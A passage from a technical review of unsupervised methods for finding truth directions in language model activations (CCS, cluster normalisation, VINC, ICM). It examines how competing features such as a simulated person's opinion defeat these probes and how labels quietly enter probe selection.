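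With this change, the three properties are compatible, which Ackerman and Ben-David prove using a score they call relative margin. Each group has one of its items as its centre. For every other item, the score divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The centres are the ones that make this average smallest, and a lower score means a better grouping.

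They then add a fourth requirement, because the first three would allow a score to depend on which particular items were grouped together. If some rearrangement of the items preserves every distance and turns one grouping into another, both groupings must get the same score. This requirement seems hard to object to, and it limits what any such index can do for probes. Suppose the opinion and the truth had the same half-gap and the same noise, and the items were arranged symmetrically. Swapping the two axes would preserve every distance and turn the opinion split into the truth split, so any score that meets the requirement would have to be the same for both splits.

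An index can therefore rank one of the two features above the other only if their geometry differs. To use an index to find truth, a researcher needs some reason beyond the formulas to think that truth has a particular shape in the activations, such as forming cleaner or rounder clusters than competing features do.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, take the argument further. They hold that the main obstacle to comparing clustering algorithms is that a grouping can't be judged without knowing why someone wants it and what they will do with it. On this view, clustering is not a mathematical problem that can be separated from its use. Someone studying how models respond to other people's views might want exactly the split by Alice's opinion, while someone checking the reviews themselves would find it useless. Both would have the same activations, and every index would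 give them the same score.

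## Stricter tests built from the structure of truth

Internal validity indices use only the distances between items, so they can't distinguish truth from an opinion with the same geometry. But truth has a logical structure. A statement and its denial have opposite truth values, rewording a statement doesn't change its truth value, and knowing the true answers to some questions makes it easier to predict the true answers to others. Each of these properties gives a test that needs no labels.

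### Consistency on new questions

The simplest test is to compute the CCS loss on questions outside the training set. A probe that fits coin flips should do badly. If it gives confident but unrelated outputs to the two texts of a new pair, the combinations (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) are about equally likely. Their losses are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.75.

As a baseline, a probe that gives every text the same output p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. In the 2023 experiments, some accurate probes had a higher loss than this on new questions. Those probes had trained with a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the loss on new questions became much worse, while accuracy fell only somewhat.

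Overconfidence explains part of this. A probe's answer depends only on which text of the pair gets the higher total, so dividing all the weights by 10 never changes an answer, but it can change the loss a lot. In the earlier example, outputs of 0.99 and 0.6 had a loss of about 0.7. After the division, the outputs are about 0.61 and 0.51, with a loss of about 0.28. Selecting by held-out loss can therefore rule out a good probe because its weights are too large. A fairer comparison would first rescale each probe to have the lowest possible loss on a separate set of unlabelled pairs.

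Even then, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion passes, because her opinion carries over to new questions.

### Low loss and near-chance accuracy

A probe can also have a low loss and still give almost useless answers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Each contrast pair was a plain statement about science or companies and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows results for three late layers. They used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, so accuracy can't fall below 50%.

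| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes mostly detected whether a sentence contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations in the same way as Burns and colleagues, which should have prevented this.

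The probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, which may be part of the reason. Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from giving plain and negated statements different average totals, but a non-linear probe can separate them in other ways. Suppose that after normalisation half the plain statements lie at 1 and half at −1, while a fifth of the negated statements lie at 2 and the rest at −0.5. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a network that can pick out values near 1 and −1 separates them perfectly. Non-linearity can't be the full explanation if linear probes failed too, and the researchers got similar results from a variety of set-ups.

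We could catch the probes at layers 60 and 56 without labels, because they classify nearly every plain statement as true. This check would miss the probe at layer 52, which tracks some other consistent feature that the researchers didn't identify.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no coherence test can isolate truth. Their example is the property of being true and commonly believed. The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to one.

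The sum is right, but the example is weaker than it looks, because a CCS probe must apply the same property to both texts of a pair. Suppose few people believe the true half. Then neither half is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that combination outputs 0 for both and has a loss of 1. A probe for "most people believe this" outputs 0 for the true half and 1 for the false half, so its loss is 0. The consistency test therefore penalises the combination but not majority opinion, which is also on their list and is the more worrying competitor.

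### Consistency relative to variance

A direction along which the activations barely vary looks consistent whatever the texts are about. To correct for this, Schouten and Bloem compare the variation in the pairs' sums to the overall variation in the activations.

Let a and b be the totals of the two texts in a pair, after normalisation. Adding up over all the pairs gives

Σ(a + b)² = Σ(a² + b²) + 2Σab

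The left side measures the variation in the pair sums, and Σ(a² + b²) measures the overall variation. If the two texts always get opposite totals, the left side is zero however large the overall variation is. Dividing the left side by Σ(a² + b²) gives a ratio that is 0 when the totals are always opposite, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are always equal. Subtracting Σ(a² + b²) from the left side instead leaves 2Σab, which is very negative for a direction that is both consistent and salient.

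The subtraction turns the search into a standard problem in linear algebra. Write X⁺ and X⁻ for the matrices that hold the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, one text per row, and w for a direction of length 1. Then

2Σab = wᵀMw, where M = (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺

We want the w that makes −wᵀMw as large as possible. At the best direction, a tiny turn leaves the score unchanged, and this requires

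−Mw = λw

for some number λ. So w is an eigenvector of −M, and multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that its score is λ, the eigenvalue. Because M is symmetric, its eigenvectors can all be at right angles to one another, which gives a complete list of directions ranked by score. Searching for directions along which the pair differences vary unusually much gives the same list, since Σ(a − b)² = Σ(a² + b²) − 2Σab.

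This measure removes features that are salient but inconsistent. At the full stop after a statement, the top eigenvector was 99% accurate on the city statements and 93% accurate on the Amazon reviews, while the top principal component was near chance on both.

Testing for consistency doesn't remove a salient feature that is also consistent. In the earlier example, with opinions at 3 and −3 and truth at 1 and −1, each pair adds 18 to the opinion's score and 2 to the truth's. If the score is instead the ratio of the pair sums' variance to the overall variation per pair, the two features tie at 0 when there is no noise. If each text also has independent noise with a variance of 1, the pair sums have a variance of 2 along both directions, while the overall variation per pair is 20 for the opinion and 4 for the truth. The ratios are then 0.1 and 0.5, so the opinion still looks more consistent.

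The ratio also fails when there are few pairs. By the earlier counting argument, 600 pairs can leave a 599-dimensional space of directions that give the two texts of every pair opposite totals, and all of these directions have a perfect ratio of 0. Schouten and Bloem found that the two versions usually performed about equally well, and used subtraction for the rest of their analysis.

### When one direction stands out

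The eigenvalues are useful even if nobody uses the top direction as a probe. If the two texts in each pair differ in only one respect, the largest eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, the data contain several directions that are about equally consistent. The datasets with this pattern were the ones on which CCS gave different results from different seeds.

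Near-ties make results unstable. Suppose two features have eigenvalues of 10 and 2, and noise in the sample adds 1 to the matrix entries that link them. The top direction turns by about 7 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 9, the same noise turns it by about 32 degrees, so the probe detects a mixture of both features. CCS has a different objective and a random start, but its objective also gives little basis for choosing among directions that score almost the same.

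A large gap indicates that the dataset has one dominant contrast, but it is much less informative about which feature that contrast reflects. A score of 18 for Alice's opinion and 2 for the truth would produce the pattern a researcher hopes to see. A researcher who took the gap as a sign of truth would therefore be most confident where the competing feature was strongest.

The list of eigenvectors can help when the researcher knows which features to expect. Schouten and Bloem took statements that place a city in a country and wrote four versions of each, with the right or wrong country and with or without a "not". They then combined all six possible pairs of versions. The top two directions were the ones described earlier, first truth and then whether the claim would be true without the "not". The third detected the "not". This ranking came from data designed to vary only these features.

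### Sentiment first, truth second

COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, was less tidy. Its two largest eigenvalues stood out from the rest, which suggested two consistent features.

Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction tracked sentiment. In one prompt, a scientist conducted an experiment. The text with "She fabricated her data" as the effect scored 3.9, and the text with "She validated her theory" scored −2.9. When the choices were about equally pleasant, the scores were close to zero. For a prompt about a driver who pushed the gas pedal, "The car accelerated" and "The car door opened" both scored between 0 and 0.4.

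Reading examples can lead to the wrong name for a feature. In seven of the ten high-scoring examples printed in the paper, the unpleasant answer is also the less plausible one by common sense. Someone who saw only those ten could have concluded that the direction detected implausible answers, then reversed it to get a truth probe. But over the whole dataset, the direction did barely better than guessing.

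The next direction was right 70% of the time, so the researchers think it probably represents truth. But they needed labels to measure that accuracy, and the eigenvalues alone don't show that the second direction is the right one. A rule such as "skip the first" wouldn't work in general, because truth's place in such lists varies. When the researchers ranked the principal components of the pair differences instead, the most accurate of the top five was the second for COPA (71%) and RTE (68%), the first for the film reviews (87%), and the fourth for number comparisons read at the full stop (94%).

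The eigenvalues were a useful warning about COPA and narrowed the choice to two candidates. A person then had to recognise that one of them was sentiment, and confirming the other required labels.

### Removing competing features before training

Instead of ranking the consistent features, we could try to remove the unwanted ones before training. Ordinary normalisation removes only what all the "positive" texts have in common, so it leaves the combination of a planted word with the final answer. Suppose this combination adds 3 to "positive" texts containing "Banana" and −3 to those containing "Shed", with the signs reversed for "negative" texts, while truth adds 1 or −1. Over the whole dataset, the 3s and −3s cancel, so subtracting the average removes nothing. But if we normalise the "Banana" pairs separately, their "positive" texts lie at 4 or 2, and subtracting the average of 3 leaves 1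 or −1, which is truth's contribution.

The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* does this without knowing which words to look for:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair.
2. Cluster these averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately.
4. Train any unsupervised probe on the result.

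Clustering the averages is meant to preserve the truth signal. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, so the contributions of truth and falsehood cancel in the average, while anything both texts contain, such as "Banana" or a remark by Alice, remains.

The table gives the accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column is for a probe trained with labels.

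| Competing feature | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains with random words are large, and the researchers also found improvements on other models. The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret because, on Mistral-7B, few CCS probes tracked her opinion even with ordinary normalisation. Most were near chance, so the method helped even though there were few opinion probes to correct.

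Clustering also risks removing the truth. Both texts of a pair contain the same film review, so the review's sentiment, like Alice's opinion, remains in their average. If the clusters divided the reviews into good and bad, every "positive" text in the cluster of good reviews would be true. Subtracting their average would then remove the truth, just as it removed "Banana". The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on the pair averages containing no information about the right answer. This can't be strictly true for film reviews, so the method works only if other features dominate the clusters. Because it removes whatever is most salient in the averages, it is harmful when the competing feature is less salient than the sentiment.

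Canavan and colleagues tested cluster normalisation again in 2026 on school mathematics problems, adding a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers. It didn't appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component probe. One possible reason is that Alice's remark uses one of the same two words for every review, whereas the professor's remark contains a different number for each problem. Telling whether the professor agrees with the first solution requires matching that number to the solutions, which may not produce clear clusters in the averages. The test covered one planted feature on one model, but the professor's remark is closer to what a researcher might face than "Banana" and "Shed".

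### Paraphrases

A truth probe should give the same answer to two statements that mean the same thing. In 2023, a team from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, and elsewhere built this into a method called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. It needs several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. Let A and B be a probe's totals for a statement and its negation, each averaged over the paraphrases. The method looks for the direction that maximises

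α[Var(A) + Var(B)] − 2γ Cov(A, B) − β × (variance among paraphrases)

where α, γ and β set the importance of each part. With α and γ equal and β at zero, this is the principal-component probe applied to the averages. The whole expression is quadratic in the direction, so the best direction is again the top eigenvector of a matrix. A later version, VINC-S, adds a term for labelled examples. Laurito and colleagues made VINC the default in their software package and note that it trains faster than CCS.

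The paraphrase term penalises probes that track wording. Suppose a truth probe gives three paraphrases totals of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, while a probe that checks whether the number of letters is even gives them 3, −3 and 3. The variance among paraphrases is about 0.007 for the first probe and 8 for the second, which cancels the advantage of the second probe's larger totals. A probe for sentiment, or for what most people believe, still passes because both depend on meaning.

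The team tested VINC-S on 12 tasks, using models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice" (unrelated to the film reviewer) and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

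Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648. A probe that used only labels scored 0.63, and one that used only variance and negation consistency scored 0.611. All the best settings included variance but not negation consistency, which made results worse when included. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The differences are small, and the team chose among many settings after seeing the scores. They call the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They also note that the probes read activations at the answer word, a position that the models' fine-tuning hadn't covered.

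Still, the result fits poorly with the idea behind CCS, which was that negation consistency would identify the truth. Variance was supposed to be an unprincipled extra, and the team had expected it to be useless.

### Labels that predict one another

The tests so far ask whether a direction behaves consistently. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the newer method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has no direction at all. It searches over sets of labels for one in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score of a set is

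α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled questions) − (number of contradictions)

where yᵢ is the label of question xᵢ and P is the probability that the model gives to that label after reading the other questions and labels in its prompt. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to about −10.5. If the labels are coin flips and it can do no better than 0.5, they add up to about −69. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct.

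There are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so the search goes step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick a question and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradiction by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

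Random labels fail this test even on the training data, where a CCS probe could fit them. ICM can also help with sign ambiguity because its labels are the words "True" and "False". The model has learned the usual meaning of these words from text, so reversing every label should make the labels harder to predict. On TruthfulQA, starting from all-wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

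The table compares the accuracy of ICM and CCS in percent. The last column gives the accuracy after training on the benchmark's own labels, except in the last row, where the labels come from crowd workers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Helpful and harmless responses (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

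CCS benefited from labels because the researchers reported its best layer and the better of its two signs, but the ICM scores come from fine-tuning the model on the labels its search found, while a CCS probe only reads activations. ICM's lead is therefore partly due to fine-tuning, and it doesn't show how well mutual predictability would choose among candidate probes. A researcher could test that directly by putting some of each probe's answers in the prompt and measuring how well the model predicts the rest.

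The penalty for contradictions played a minor part in these results. Removing it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca, the search without it nearly always ended by giving every question the same label, so the penalty helped there by blocking a trivial solution. The researchers credit most of the success to mutual predictability.

ICM fails when the model wouldn't readily infer the wanted concept. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as they expected. Nothing in the question points to the sun, so no method without labels could have succeeded.

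A competing concept is harder to rule out when the model can easily infer it. If every label matched Alice's stated opinion, a few examples would probably be enough for the model to predict the rest, because her opinion is written in each prompt, so this labelling would score very well. Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM itself, but they tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by repeatedly feeding the model's answers back to it. That method ended up marking liberal claims as correct.

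### What coherence rewards

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests what kind of errors ICM makes. The researchers randomly changed some labels in a correct set until the set was as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with these labels worked substantially worse than prompts with ICM's labels, so ICM's errors evidently fit a pattern that the model can follow. This helps performance when the pattern is nearly the right one, but a wrong concept would also produce errors that fit a pattern.

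*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with a related quantity, coherence, in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. The logarithms of the predicted probabilities add up to the log-probability of the entire labelling. The paper argues that the two measures roughly agree for large sets of weakly related questions, because additional labels soon stop improving the model's predictions.

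A labelling's joint log-probability and its mutual predictability can differ in a way that matters for ties. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, the model gives a probability of 1/2 to labels that follow the truth and 1/1,024 to labels that follow Alice's opinion, and that either concept determines every label. The base-2 log-probabilities are then −1 for the truth labelling and −10 for the opinion labelling. But once the model has seen all the other labels, it can predict the remaining one with near certainty in both cases, so the two labellings tie on mutual predictability. The difference of 9 is trivial beside the total for thousands of noisy labels, but it is the only thing that favours the truth in this example, and mutual predictability leaves it out.

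*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later applied ICM to opinions deliberately, having the model answer as a particular kind of person would, such as someone from a given country. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, prompts with ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy, against 71.2% with correct labels. The method matched correct labels on all four of the paper's datasets. Labels of the same accuracy but lower coherence again did worse. The results varied by country, with clear gains for Turkey and Jordan, no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and a loss for Brazil.

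This shows that ICM can represent different people's values, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model itself treats as true, because the most coherent labelling can reflect the views of whichever person the prompt suggests.

### Beliefs that pass every logical test

One response is to require probes to satisfy more logical constraints. Burns and colleagues suggested adding consistency constraints to improve CCS, and Canavan and colleagues express hope for more sophisticated consistency properties, which they didn't study.

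Checking more logical rules can rule out some competitors that pass the negation test, such as a probe for majority opinion. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A majority-opinion probe would label A true, B true, and "A and B" false, which is a contradiction.

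The average opinion is harder to rule out. Two-thirds of these people believe A, two-thirds believe B and one-third believe both. These numbers satisfy the laws of probability, which require the conjunction to have a probability of at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. CCS couldn't use such a test anyway, because its outputs aren't probability estimates. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a higher loss than 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

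The answers of a person with consistent beliefs pass all of these tests, even if some of those beliefs are false. A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them would be true in some possible world. A test that uses only logic has to accept the truth whichever of these worlds is the real one, so it has to accept every consistent set of answers. If a language model represents the beliefs of a person who is coherent but mistaken about companies, for example, logic alone can't reject that person's answers in favour of the truth. Paraphrase tests don't help, because the person would answer each paraphrase the same way. Mutual predictability uses more than logic, but a coherent person's answers are also easy to predict from one another.

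It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The best evidence was the experiment in which some CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's unstated mistakes about companies. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a failure to reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate with either kind of normalisation.

They did find that the prompt mattered. On a dataset of common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation made no real difference, and they concluded that it can't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model simulates. But a probe trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the truth was about equally easy to read in each case. The plain prompt may therefore have made the truth harder for CCS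 to find without changing whose knowledge the model represented.

The usual reply to the objection is that imperfect tests are still useful. Held-out loss removes memorised noise, relative consistency removes salient features that don't reverse with the answer, paraphrases remove accidents of wording, and conjunctions remove majority verdicts. A researcher is much better off choosing among a few coherent points of view than among 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings.

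Stricter tests help only if the truth passes them, and a real model's knowledge is uneven. It may encode a fact but not its negation, or a claim in one wording but not in another. Some accurate probes had a worse held-out loss than a constant answer, and negation consistency made VINC-S worse at finding the truth. A simulated person's simple, firmly stated opinion could pass such tests more easily than the model's own knowledge, and stricter tests would then favour the simulated person.

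## Labels that enter unnoticed, and how few would be enough

If several coherent points of view pass every logical test, choosing between them requires information from outside the unlabelled data. In many published results on "unsupervised" probes, researchers already used labels to settle choices that the training objective left open. Using labels to grade a finished probe is harmless, but if researchers use the grades to choose which probe to report, someone without labels couldn't make the same choice.

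### Where the labels came in

Researchers usually make these choices by accuracy or by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Reversing a probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so anyone who keeps the better of the two signs never reports less than 0.5.

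| Choice | Study | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Burns and colleagues; Farquhar and colleagues; *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, for CCS | Keep the sign with the higher accuracy |
| Sign | Canavan and colleagues | Keep the sign with the higher AUROC |
| Layer | *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, for CCS | Report the layer with the highest accuracy |
| Layer | Canavan and colleagues | Use the layer where CCS does best on unaltered school mathematics |
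| Wording | Burns and colleagues, in a test with few examples | Train on the wording that makes the model's own answers most accurate |
| Balance | Burns and colleagues | Draw equally many questions with each answer |
| Datasets | The 2023 experiments with untrained probes | Keep datasets where a probe trained with labels reaches 90% |
| Datasets | Schouten and Bloem, in their test of the two loss terms | Keep datasets where CCS has already done well |

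Each of these studies disclosed its rule. Burns and colleagues said they chose the sign this way for simplicity, and Farquhar and colleagues named the step "truth-disambiguation". Balancing the data also helped the method that CCS was compared with, which used the models' own answers. To correct those answers for bias, Burns and colleagues moved the threshold until half fell on each side, which added about 5 points of accuracy. Half was the right share only because they had used labels to balance the data.

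Labels can enter even earlier, when someone writes the pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which nobody can write without knowing which half is true. The method doesn't use that knowledge. It finds the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest, and this depends only on the product of each difference with itself. Swapping the two halves of a pair multiplies the difference by −1, which leaves the product unchanged. Someone writing a CCS pair doesn't need to know the answer, because "Yes" and "No" fit any question.

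Researchers do make some choices without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes adjusting one setting of its search by watching how fast the search ran. The researchers also found their results suspiciously good, so they reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. Burns and colleagues used the CCS loss to choose between the encoder, which reads the text, and the decoder, which writes the answer, in models such as UnifiedQA.

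A probe chosen without labels can be a bad one. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained CCS probes on UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, using BoolQ questions. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, so someone choosing by confidence would have picked it, but it was only 52.3% accurate, against 97.8% for the decoder probe.

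### A setting tuned on accuracy

Fry and colleagues also proposed a new loss for contrast pairs. Let a and b be a probe's totals for the two texts of a pair, with weights of length 1. The loss is

λ × average of (a + b)² − (1 − λ) × average of (a − b)²

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher has to set. The loss is low when the totals are opposite and far apart. At λ = 0, only the differences count, which gives the principal-component probe. At λ = ½, the loss is twice the average of ab, so minimising it gives the top direction in Schouten and Bloem's later method.

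Fry and colleagues searched for λ in two ways. In one search they tried to match the direction that CCS finds, and in the other they used labels to get the highest accuracy. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five datasets and the activations of several models.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| New loss, λ set to match CCS | 71.8% |
| Principal component | 73.1% |
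| New loss, λ set with labels | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 86.7% |

The new loss beats CCS by 4.5 points, but 3.8 of those points come from choosing λ with labels. The gain is also uneven, with 10 points on DeBERTa and a small loss on UnifiedQA's decoder. Fry and colleagues list this use of labels as a limitation and suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to set λ. That seems likely, since picking one of 16 values takes only four bits of information.

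### What a free sign is worth

On 100 questions, a probe that guesses at random gets about 50 right, and its score differs from 50 by 4.0 on average. If a researcher then chooses whichever sign scores higher, the reported accuracy averages 54%. This gain shrinks as the test grows, to 0.4 points with 10,000 questions.

An untrained probe gains more, and a larger test doesn't remove the gain. Its weights are random, but questions with similar activations get similar totals, so it tends to be right or wrong about whole groups of questions at once. Its accuracy can therefore be well above or below 50%.

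Suppose the differences between the two texts in each pair form a round, bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, and a line through its centre separates the pairs by which text is true. A random probe also splits the cloud with a line through the centre, and the share of questions it gets wrong is the angle between the two lines divided by 180 degrees. Once we choose the better sign for the probe, that angle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, so the accuracy averages 75%, however many questions we use. For a round cloud in ten dimensions, the average is about 59%.

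The untrained probes that Fry and colleagues tested averaged 73% on DeBERTa. On GPT-Neo they averaged 56.0%, slightly above CCS at 55.1%.

Choosing the sign again for every test set uses more label information than choosing it once. Burns and colleagues describe taking the better sign on "a given test set". If they did this separately for each dataset when they tested whether probes transfer, a probe that classified 80% of film reviews and 20% of topics correctly would have scored 80% on both. With one sign for both datasets, it would average 50%.

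Choosing a layer as well as a sign inflates the score further. If each of 30 layers had an independent probe that answered at random, the best combination of layer and sign would score roughly 62% on 100 questions. Real layers resemble one another, so the true effect should be smaller. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measures it by swapping true and false at random within each pair, rerunning the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and recording the best AUROC. With 45 pairs, the randomized labels gave 0.588 on average and more than 0.664 about one time in 20. The real labels gave 0.938, which is too high for selection alone to explain, but selection might explain an accuracy in the low 60s on a small test.

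### How many labels a choice needs

A researcher could instead ask openly for a few labels. If they contain no errors, each yes-or-no label can at most halve the list of candidate probes. Four labels can distinguish up to 16 candidates and five up to 32, so picking one of 20 takes at least five.

Five labels are enough only if each question splits the remaining candidates about evenly, from 20 to 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1. In the worst case, each candidate disagrees with the rest on just one question, a different one for each. Each label may then remove only one candidate, so the search can take 19 labels. The arithmetic also assumes that one of the 20 is right about every question. The 20 perpendicular directions found in UnifiedQA mostly gave the same answers, so the choice among them mattered less.

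Without a short list, the number of labels needed rises steeply. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) analyses a learner that searches over all directions and picks which unlabelled items to have labelled. Its bound on the number of labels is proportional to n log(n/ρ), where n is the number of dimensions and ρ is the required angular precision. For GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, this comes to tens of thousands before any constant factor. This is an upper limit for one kind of search, so other methods may need far fewer, but it shows how many labels the unlabelled training could save if it really can reduce the options to 20.

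Ordinary training can work with only a few labels of one kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding many negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, this advantage nearly disappeared.

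Those negatives are labels too, although they're easy to get when nearly all of a model's behaviour is fine. Tyagi and Heimersheim held back no labels for tuning in their main results, reasoning that someone with a handful of examples couldn't spare any. It is still hard to keep labels out of the choice of probes and layers completely. Their averages cover the five probes with the highest AUROC, and for one model they used the layer that an earlier study had found to be best.

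### Label the questions in dispute

Suppose one probe tracks truth, another tracks a competing feature, and the two agree on 95% of questions. On average, only one random label in 20 distinguishes them, so it takes 59 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But a researcher can find the questions they disagree on without labels, by comparing the probes' answers. A pool of 1,000 questions would contain about 50, and one correct label on any of them would show which probe tracks truth.

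Real probes also make mistakes, which makes a single label less decisive. Let a and b be the accuracies of two probes, and D the share of questions on which they disagree. Exactly one of them is right about each disputed question, so the probe with accuracy a is right about

½ + (a − b)/(2D)

of them. If a truth probe is 90% accurate, an opinion probe is 50% accurate and they disagree on half the questions, the truth probe is right about 90% of the disputed ones. One label picks the better probe 90% of the time, and the majority of three labels does so 97% of the time. If the accuracies are 91% and 89% and the probes disagree on 10% of questions, the better probe wins only 60% of disputes. It would take about 65 labels to be 95% sure of choosing correctly, but a wrong choice costs only two points.

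A few labels are also usually enough to choose a probe's sign. If the probe is 71% accurate, one label gives the right sign 71% of the time, and 21 labels give it about 98% of the time.

All this requires correct labels on the questions where the probes disagree, and those may be the hardest to get. If the competing feature is what people believe, these are the questions people get wrong. A labeller who shares the common belief will choose the wrong probe, and more labels from people like this will only make the researcher more confident in it.

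### Planted features as a rejection test

One substitute for labels is a feature that the researcher controls. Farquhar and colleagues offer their altered prompts as sanity checks for future methods, and these can serve as a rejection test:

1. Add a distractor to every question, such as a remark whose content depends on a coin flip.
2. Train a probe with the procedure under test.
3. Compare its answers with the distractor, and with the reverse of the distractor.
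4. Discard the procedure if either match is well above chance. With 400 questions, 55% is already two standard deviations above it.

The test needs no labels for truth, because the researcher knows what the distractor was. It is also hard to pass, and CCS, the principal-component probe and k-means would all fail it, because on Chinchilla they tracked Alice's opinion.

A failure shows that a salient enough competitor can mislead the procedure, and nobody knows in advance whether the real data contain one. The procedure may still be right about the original questions, since the same methods classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention Alice. A graded version of the test might be fairer. Farquhar and colleagues made Alice's opinion stronger by repeating it, so a researcher could rank procedures by how much repetition it takes to mislead each one.

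A procedure can pass the distractor test without finding truth. One that returns noise passes because noise doesn't match the distractor. One that follows another feature already in the data also passes, as CCS might if it follows sentiment on COPA. The distractor may also be too weak, since extra punctuation barely affected methods that a professor's remark badly disrupted. And anyone who tries 50 procedures and keeps the one that resists the Alice distractor has tuned it to that distractor, so the final check needs one that the researcher hasn't used before.

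Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods will avoid distractors as crude as random words but will still confuse what a model knows with what a simulated character believes. A planted remark is a poor test of this confusion, because a probe can follow the remark by matching words.

### Easy labels for hard questions

Another substitute is easy-to-hard transfer, which uses labels from questions that people can answer. Canavan and colleagues combined it with unsupervised training in two ways. Their easy set consisted of number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in early tests.

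One hybrid method trains a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The hard questions are meant to supply the salient features, and the easy labels are meant to exclude the irrelevant ones. The easy labels should also determine the probe's sign, though a probe trained on "larger than" statements can give reversed answers on "smaller than" statements.

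The other hybrid uses the ensemble of random probes or principal components described earlier, but weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy set instead of by consensus. The weights are proportional to e^(AUROC/0.1), so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. If one probe out of 128 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the best probe still gets only 30% of the total weight.

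The hybrids sometimes did better than other methods, but not reliably. The ensembles of principal components that followed factual correctness on political statements did so with either kind of weighting, so the easy labels don't explain that result. The hybrids also failed to separate explicitness from toxicity, and they were overconfident about political opinions mixed with mathematics. In that mixture, an ensemble of principal components weighted by easy labels ranked even the mathematics solutions poorly.

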